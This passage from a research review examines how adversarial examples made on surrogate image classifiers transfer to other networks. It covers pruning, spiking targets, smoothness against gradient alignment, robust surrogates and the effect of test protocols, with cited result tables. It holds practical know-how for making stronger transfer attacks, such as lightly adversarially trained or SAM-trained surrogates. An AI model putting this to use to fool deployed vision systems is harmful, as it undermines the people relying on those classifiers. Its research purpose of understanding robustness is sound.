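The Carlini–Wagner attack barely transferred across architectures, so pruning had almost no transfer to reduce. Examples made on ResNet50 left an unpruned VGG19 with 78.5% accuracy, against 79.6% on unmodified images. DeepFool is the most useful of these attacks here because its examples transferred partially. Those made on ResNet50 left the unpruned versions of the other three architectures with accuracies between 41% and 43.3%, and pruning changed these by at most four percentage points.

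The one exception came with a different criterion for choosing filters, the geometric median. Removing 10% of the filters raised MobileNet's accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 18.3% and DenseNet121's from 7.1% to 18.4%, but both gains disappeared at 20%. If sparsity had caused the gains, removing more filters should not have erased them.

### Spiking targets

Spiking networks come closer to a test of sparse activations. Their units add up input over several time steps and send a pulse, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) compared spiking and ordinary targets on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Both kinds had two convolutional layers with ReLU and two fully connected layers, and the spiking networks used spikes only in the fully connected layers.

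The attacker trained an ordinary surrogate on the labels that the target returned, as in the MetaMind attack, then used it to make adversarial examples with ε = 64/255. Moshruba and Parsa tried four ways of choosing the queries on each of the three datasets. Untargeted success was lower on the spiking target in 9 of the 12 cases, and about 10 points lower on average across all 12. Targeted success was 54% lower on average in relative terms. With the most effective way of choosing queries, targeted success was 50.3% on the ordinary MNIST target and 15.4% on the spiking one.

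However, the spiking target received each image as random spikes. At each of ten time steps, each pixel produced a spike with a probability equal to its brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.5 thus gives five spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Raising its brightness by the full budget adds only 2.5 spikes on average, not much more than the noise. The same image could also get different labels on different queries, so the attacker trained the surrogate on partly random labels.

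To reduce this noise, Moshruba and Parsa let the attacker query each image five times and keep the most frequent label. They tried this on MNIST with one of the four query methods.

| Target and queries | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one query | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking, one query | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, majority of five queries | 63.6% | 12.0% |

With five queries per image, the spiking target was no harder to attack than the ordinary one, so most of its apparent resistance in this test came from random labels rather than sparse activity. In other cases, some of the remaining resistance could arise because the surrogate had the same architecture as the ordinary target. A fairer comparison would use direct encoding, which feeds the pixel values into the spiking network unchanged at every step, so the same image always gets the same label.

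### A test of ReLU's silent units

None of these experiments isolates ReLU's activation sparsity as a cause of poor transfer. The pruning studies changed weights, and the spiking study changed both the target's units and its input encoding. The best evidence comes from experiments described earlier. BPA's gains suggest that gradient sparsity hurts transfer somewhat, but Kurakin and colleagues' ELU surrogate, whose activation never has a zero slope, did only about as well as their ReLU surrogates.

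A proper control would vary the share of silent units within one architecture. An experimenter could train several ReLU networks with different penalties on their hidden outputs, so that perhaps 40%, 60% and 80% of the units are silent on a typical image. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work that made convolutional networks sparser with such a penalty. The penalty also changes the weights, so each network needs a matching leaky ReLU network with the same accuracy and the same share of negative inputs to its units, but a slope of 0.3 instead of zero for those inputs.

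All of these networks would serve as surrogates against the same separately trained targets, some with ReLU and some with GELU. If silent units make a surrogate worse, attack success should fall as the share of silent units rises in the ReLU networks, but fall much less in their leaky partners. If it falls equally in both groups, the cause is the change in the weights. For sparsity to support the claim that ReLU surrogates work poorly against smooth targets, it would have to reduce the ReLU networks' success more against GELU targets than against ReLU ones.

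## Which surrogates transfer best: smoother ones or more similar ones?

An attacker can improve a surrogate by training it differently, without changing its activation function or architecture. A small amount of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against itself, works surprisingly well. It makes the surrogate smoother, but too much of it makes the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of ordinary networks. Comparing training methods can therefore help separate the effects of smoothness and gradient alignment.

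### A little adversarial training

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed in the strength of their adversarial training, measured as the maximum length of a training perturbation (0 is ordinary training). They took one ImageNet photograph from each of 1,000 classes, chose a random wrong label for each, and ran a targeted attack towards that label for 300 steps at ε = 16/255. The table shows how often the target networks returned the chosen label.

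| Training strength | Average of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of strength 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.07 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. This is tiny compared with the attack's limit, which lets each value change by up to 16 steps.

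ReLU alone can't explain why the ordinary surrogate did so badly against ViT, which uses GELU. The surrogate is a ReLU network at every training strength, yet success against ViT rose from 3.9% to 33.4%.

Every convolutional target was easiest to fool with a surrogate of strength about 0.1, but the best strength depends on the attack. The figures above come from an attack that raises the chosen label's raw score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the averages on the eight convolutional networks were 12.8%, 53.5% and 61.2%, so the surrogate with strength 1 did best.

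Springer and colleagues explain the pattern by the features each network uses. Ordinary networks each rely on different fragile features, whereas a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A strongly robust network doesn't use most fragile features, so an attack on it doesn't change many of the features that ordinary targets use. As a check, they made examples whose activations in the surrogate's last hidden layer match those of another image, and these also transferred best from slightly robust surrogates.

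Adversarial examples from the ordinary surrogate failed against targets adversarially trained at strength 3, but the attack success rate rose as the surrogate became more robust.

### Smoothness gained and alignment lost

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who restated the lower bound on transfer using a local measure of smoothness, tried to explain why there is a best strength. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

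To compare surrogates, they averaged gradient alignment and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives over a sample of images. A lower average eigenvalue means a smoother model.

Adversarial training lowers the curvature because of what it minimises. The loss on an adversarially changed training image is

J(x + δ) = J(x) + [J(x + δ) − J(x)].

If the ordinary loss has a minimum at x, its slope there is zero, and the bracket is at most about ½σr² for a perturbation of length r, where σ is the largest eigenvalue. Training therefore penalises curvature, and doubling the perturbation budget used in training quadruples the penalty. In practice the slope at a training image is rarely zero, so training penalises the slope too.

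As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the adversarial training, the surrogate's curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target's fell slowly throughout. This would explain the peak in transfer, because light training provides most of the available smoothness with little loss of alignment, and heavier training mostly reduces alignment further.

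They suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training images lie outside the range of natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target. If so, other changes to the training data should also reduce alignment. They tested four common changes: Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another; Cutout, which blanks out a patch; and label smoothing, which makes the labels slightly uncertain.

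Cutout, label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix all reduced the surrogate's alignment with an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, and about 0.035 with Mixup or CutMix. At ε = 8/255, adversarial examples from an ordinary surrogate fooled four other architectures on 81.1% of images on average. With the strongest version of each method, success fell to 65.4% for Cutout, 52.9% for label smoothing, 33.5% for Mixup and 19.1% for CutMix.

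Label smoothing is the most informative of the four because it made the surrogates smoother and still hurt transfer. The added smoothness didn't make up for losing two thirds of the alignment.

### Other ways to a smoother surrogate

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a gradient to the training loss. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. The first penalises the loss's gradient with respect to the image, the second the gradients of all the network's output scores with respect to the image (the Jacobian), and the third the loss's gradient with respect to the weights.

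At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the training loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly.

The table shows the average untargeted success rate on four other architectures for each dataset. The cosine similarity is with an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For adversarial training, the cosine similarity comes from a lightly trained surrogate, which may not be the one used to measure the success rates.

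| Surrogate's training | Cosine | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNette, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 55.2% | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.139 | 57.0% | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 59.5% | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2% | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.6% | 90.5% | 31.4% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 75.9% | 97.1% | 52.1% |
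| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 81.0% | 98.4% | 77.3% |

The input-gradient penalty comes closest to isolating smoothness. It left the cosine almost unchanged but raised success on CIFAR-10 by 14 points at ε = 8/255. The gain was only 4 points at ε = 4/255, as expected if smoothness matters more for larger perturbations. The penalty also shrinks the surrogate's gradients, but signed steps don't depend on gradient length, so smaller gradients alone shouldn't help.

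The smoothest surrogate isn't always the best. Penalties on the input gradient or the Jacobian produced smoother models than SAM did, yet SAM surrogates transferred better on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gradient alignment, because only SAM improved on ordinary training in aligning the surrogate's gradients with those of networks from every other training method. On ImageNette, both penalties beat SAM by more than 15 points. The ImageNette surrogates started from fully trained ImageNet classifiers, which may have left SAM less room to find different weights. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty beat either method alone on both datasets.

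These gains are large compared with those from improving the attack. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, adding momentum to the attack on an ordinary surrogate gave an average success rate of about 60%, while plain PGD on the surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty gave 81%.

The evidence for early stopping, which means attacking a network saved before the end of training, is more indirect. Two experiments show that more training can make a surrogate worse, but neither tests early stopping on an unmodified network. Guo and colleagues deleted some of the ReLUs in a VGG-19 and retrained it, and it became a worse surrogate when they trained it for too long. Zhang and colleagues took a SAM surrogate, continued with ordinary training at a high learning rate, and attacked the networks saved along the way, a method called LGV. At ε = 4/255, success against ResNet50 fell from 76.8% to 70.8%, but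 it rose to 81.5% when they used SAM for the extra training as well.

### How the balance shifts with the budget

To compare the two influences, Zhang and colleagues correlated each with attack success across their surrogates. They also fitted a linear regression that predicts success from smoothness and alignment together. The table averages their results over the four targets for each dataset. (A positive correlation here means that smoother surrogates transferred better.)

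| Dataset | ε | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with alignment | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 84% |
| ImageNette | 4/255 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 77% |
| ImageNette | 8/255 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 78% |
| ImageNette | 16/255 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 79% |

Alignment predicted transfer better than smoothness in 22 of the 24 combinations of target and budget. The two exceptions were on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, against two of the four targets. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the share of examples that fooled the surrogate itself raised the explained variation by less than four points on average.

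The shift with ε occurs because the further the image moves, the more it matters that the surrogate's gradient remains useful along the way. On ImageNette, though, the correlation with alignment barely fell as ε grew, so only half of the shift appeared there.

These correlations probably overstate how well alignment distinguishes between good surrogates. They appear to include the heavily augmented surrogates, which had very poor alignment and very poor transfer, and a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation by themselves. An attacker also can't measure alignment without access to the target's gradients, but can measure smoothness using only the surrogate.

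One of Zhang and colleagues' own results counts against gradient alignment at the original image as the deciding factor. They attacked a VGG16 trained with Mixup. The gradients of a surrogate also trained with Mixup had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target's, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate, but the Mixup surrogate fooled the target on only 54.4% of images, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary one. The surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty had a cosine similarity of 0.073 and succeeded on 94.5%. Mixup mostly made surrogates rougher on CIFAR-10, which may be why the Mixup surrogate did worse than the ordinary one despite being better aligned.

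### Do robust networks make better surrogates?

Two recent studies disagree about how well robust surrogates, those that have undergone adversarial training or a similar defence, transfer to ordinary targets. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded that robust surrogates transfer better to both ordinary and robust targets. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that they transfer much worse to ordinary targets.

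Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures. To test transfer, they used four small architectures (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer) as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 images with MIG, which averages the surrogate's gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and adds momentum.

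Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 networks. All their robust networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. For each dataset, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust of these networks as surrogates. The table shows error rates on the targets. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over the nine attacks, with the median robust surrogate.

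| Surrogate → target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% | 77.4% |
| Robust → ordinary | 73.4% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Ordinary → robust | 51.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Robust → robust | 86.8% | 32.6% | 21.3% |

These rates include images that the targets get wrong without any attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks in the test by Fenaux and colleagues misclassified 24.2% of unmodified images. The robust surrogate therefore added about 8 points of error, compared with 33 for the ordinary surrogates.

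The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and differ only on which surrogate to use against an ordinary target. In all three tests, robust surrogates did better against robust targets. Adversarial examples also transferred better to targets trained in the same way as the surrogate, after allowing for differences in surrogate quality and target difficulty. The earlier formula for activation mismatch, which adds the two rates for matching pairs and subtracts the two for mixed pairs, puts this effect at 29, 28 and 57 points when applied to ordinary and robust training.

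Training strength and attack budget probably explain most of the difference between these results. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against perturbations of 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues attacked at the budgets RobustBench uses for its rankings, which its models were typically built to withstand. An attack at that budget often fails on the robust surrogate itself, so there is less to transfer. Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNette fit this explanation, since adversarial training of the surrogate raised average success by 5 points at ε = 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and 38 at 16/255.

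Training recipes may have biased the two studies in opposite directions. Fenaux and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks all came from one code repository, so the surrogates and targets probably shared a recipe, which helps transfer. Awad and colleagues took their ordinary networks from a published collection but trained all their robust ones themselves, and they trained the robust convolutional networks without data augmentation. Augmentation makes surrogates worse, so if the published networks had used it, this could explain some of the robust surrogates' six-point lead on ordinary targets.

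Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better. They divided 68 defended CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by robustness and used one model from each group as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks, and they concluded that the surrogate's robustness has little effect. But with ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The surrogates were also all built as defences and the targets were all robust, so the result is compatible with the benefit of very light training that Springer and colleagues found on ordinary targets.

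Results for LGV suggest that an attacker can undo a surrogate's excess robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 model as the surrogate, LGV made ordinary targets misclassify 95.5% of images, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this erases the surrogate's robustness.

They also worked out what an attacker should do without knowing whether the target is robust. With the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, an ordinary surrogate produced error rates of 58.2% on ordinary targets and 30.0% on robust ones. A robust surrogate produced 34.8% and 36.4%. If the attacker uses the ordinary surrogate with probability q, the defender is indifferent between the two kinds of target when

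58.16q + 34.84(1 − q) = 30.01q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.053. The attacker should therefore choose the robust surrogate about 95% of the time. The ordinary one has a large advantage against ordinary targets, but the defender, who would be foolish to expose an ordinary network to it often, uses one only 22% of the time. This calculation assumes that the defender cares only about accuracy under attack. The robust ImageNet networks were about four points less accurate on unmodified images, so a real defender may have good reason to use an ordinary one.

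### How the test protocol affects the answer

The choice of budget affects measured transfer as well as the ranking of robust surrogates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the most common protocol, an untargeted attack at ε = 16/255, overstates transfer because a perturbation of that size may damage the content of the image. Many networks would then fail without sharing any weakness.

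The experiment used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B as the targets, and 500 images that all the networks classified correctly. The table shows average success for plain PGD and for three attacks designed to transfer. AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, and MEF and OPS are described earlier.

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16/255 | Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | Targeted, ε = 16/255 |
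|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Transfer looks easier under the common protocol than under the stricter ones, but this doesn't prove that image damage caused the difference. A real shared weakness would also be harder to exploit if the allowed change were a quarter as large. At ε = 16/255, PGD was allowed to change each pixel by as much as OPS but fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images, so the size of the change can't explain the high rate for OPS. OPS perturbations could still damage images more because of their structure. Testing each image with perturbations made for other images would help settle this, since they would distort it about as much without targeting its own features.

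These figures are only weak evidence that ReLU surrogates transfer poorly to smooth targets, even though all three targets use GELU. At ε = 16/255, OPS had success rates of 92.8% on ViT-B and 96.6% on Swin-B when the surrogate was an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, which uses GELU, compared with 65.0% and 67.2% when it was ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. But the ConvNeXt-B examples also fooled ResNet-50 on 97.2% of images, so ConvNeXt-B seems to be a strong surrogate for any target. It differs from ResNet-50 in design and training as well as activation.

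Results from the same study support both sides of the dispute over robust surrogates. At ε = 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, including 79.0% on ResNet-50. At ε = 4/255, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images and the robust network itself on only 32.2%. The two surrogates have different architectures, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference fits the explanation based on perturbation budgets.

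In the opposite direction, from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one, PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images at ε = 4/255. Transfer from robust to ordinary was higher for six of the seven attacks tested and equal for OPS. This is partly because robust networks are harder to attack, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide each rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. PGD's figures are then 5.6% from robust to ordinary and 1.2% from ordinary to robust, so the asymmetry remains. This doesn't show that the robust network is the better surrogate for an ordinary target, which would require a comparison with a separately trained ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

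They explain the asymmetry with maps that show whether each pixel value raises the loss, lowers it or has almost no effect. The sensitive pixels cluster on the object in robust networks but are scattered in ordinary ones. A perturbation aimed at the object can also disturb an ordinary network, but much of a scattered perturbation has little effect on a robust network. The maps of robust networks agreed even across architectures, while those of ordinary networks hardly agreed.

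The shared sensitivity led to only modest transfer between robust classifiers. At ε = 4/255, PGD examples made on one robust architecture fooled another on 5.8% of images on average, and OPS examples did so on 5.9%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested systems that answer questions about images, changing only the part that processes the image. Examples transferred 6% to 12% of the time between robust versions of this part, 1% to 2% from robust versions to an ordinary one, and less than 1% from the ordinary one to robust versions.

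Transfer was far higher between purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. Examples made through one diffusion-based purifier had an average success rate of 80.4% on eight other purifiers and the undefended classifier, again at ε = 4/255. But every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights. Using one classifier throughout isolates the effect of the purifier, as intended, but an attacker without its weights would probably do worse.

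### Surrogates that differ only in random seed

Two surrogates can transfer differently even if they have the same architecture, activation and training method, because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues report that attack success rates for their three ordinary ResNet-18 surrogates varied by ±3.4 points against ResNet50, ±3.5 against VGG16, ±3.2 against Inception v3 and ±1.2 against DenseNet-121. Targeted success rates at ε = 16/255 varied by 4 to 6 points.

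The training method affects this variation. Surrogates trained with SAM varied by less than one point at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, surrogates trained with the input-gradient penalty averaged 65.2% against MobileNet v2 but varied by ±16.4 points, so training only one could have made the method look excellent or mediocre.

If the variations are standard deviations and two kinds of surrogate each vary by 3.4 points, the difference between one network of each kind has a standard deviation of 3.4 × √2, or 4.8 points. Even if the two kinds are equally good on average, a gap of up to about 9 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging over three networks of each kind reduces this margin to about 5 points, and averaging over ten reduces it to about 3. These margins are rough, since three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

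This objection does not undermine the benefit of light adversarial training, which averaged about 30 points in the tests by Springer and colleagues and recurred with three seeds in those by Zhang and colleagues. In the study by Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates had a six-point lead over ordinary ones on ordinary targets, but this result is less certain. It averages over four surrogates of each kind, and if results varied by 4 or 5 points between surrogates, the margin of error would be between 5.5 and 7 points.

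Differences between seeds can also obscure comparisons of activation functions, because the effects are small and there is often only one network of each kind. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the two ReLU copies of Inception v3 differed by five points when they were used to attack the ELU network with I-FGSM. Testing more images would measure each network more precisely but wouldn't reduce the differences between seeds. If ReLU and GELU surrogates varied as much as the ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates did, an experimenter would need at least ten of each to detect an average difference of three points between the two kinds. Targets also vary with their seeds, so the experimenter would need several separately trained targets too.
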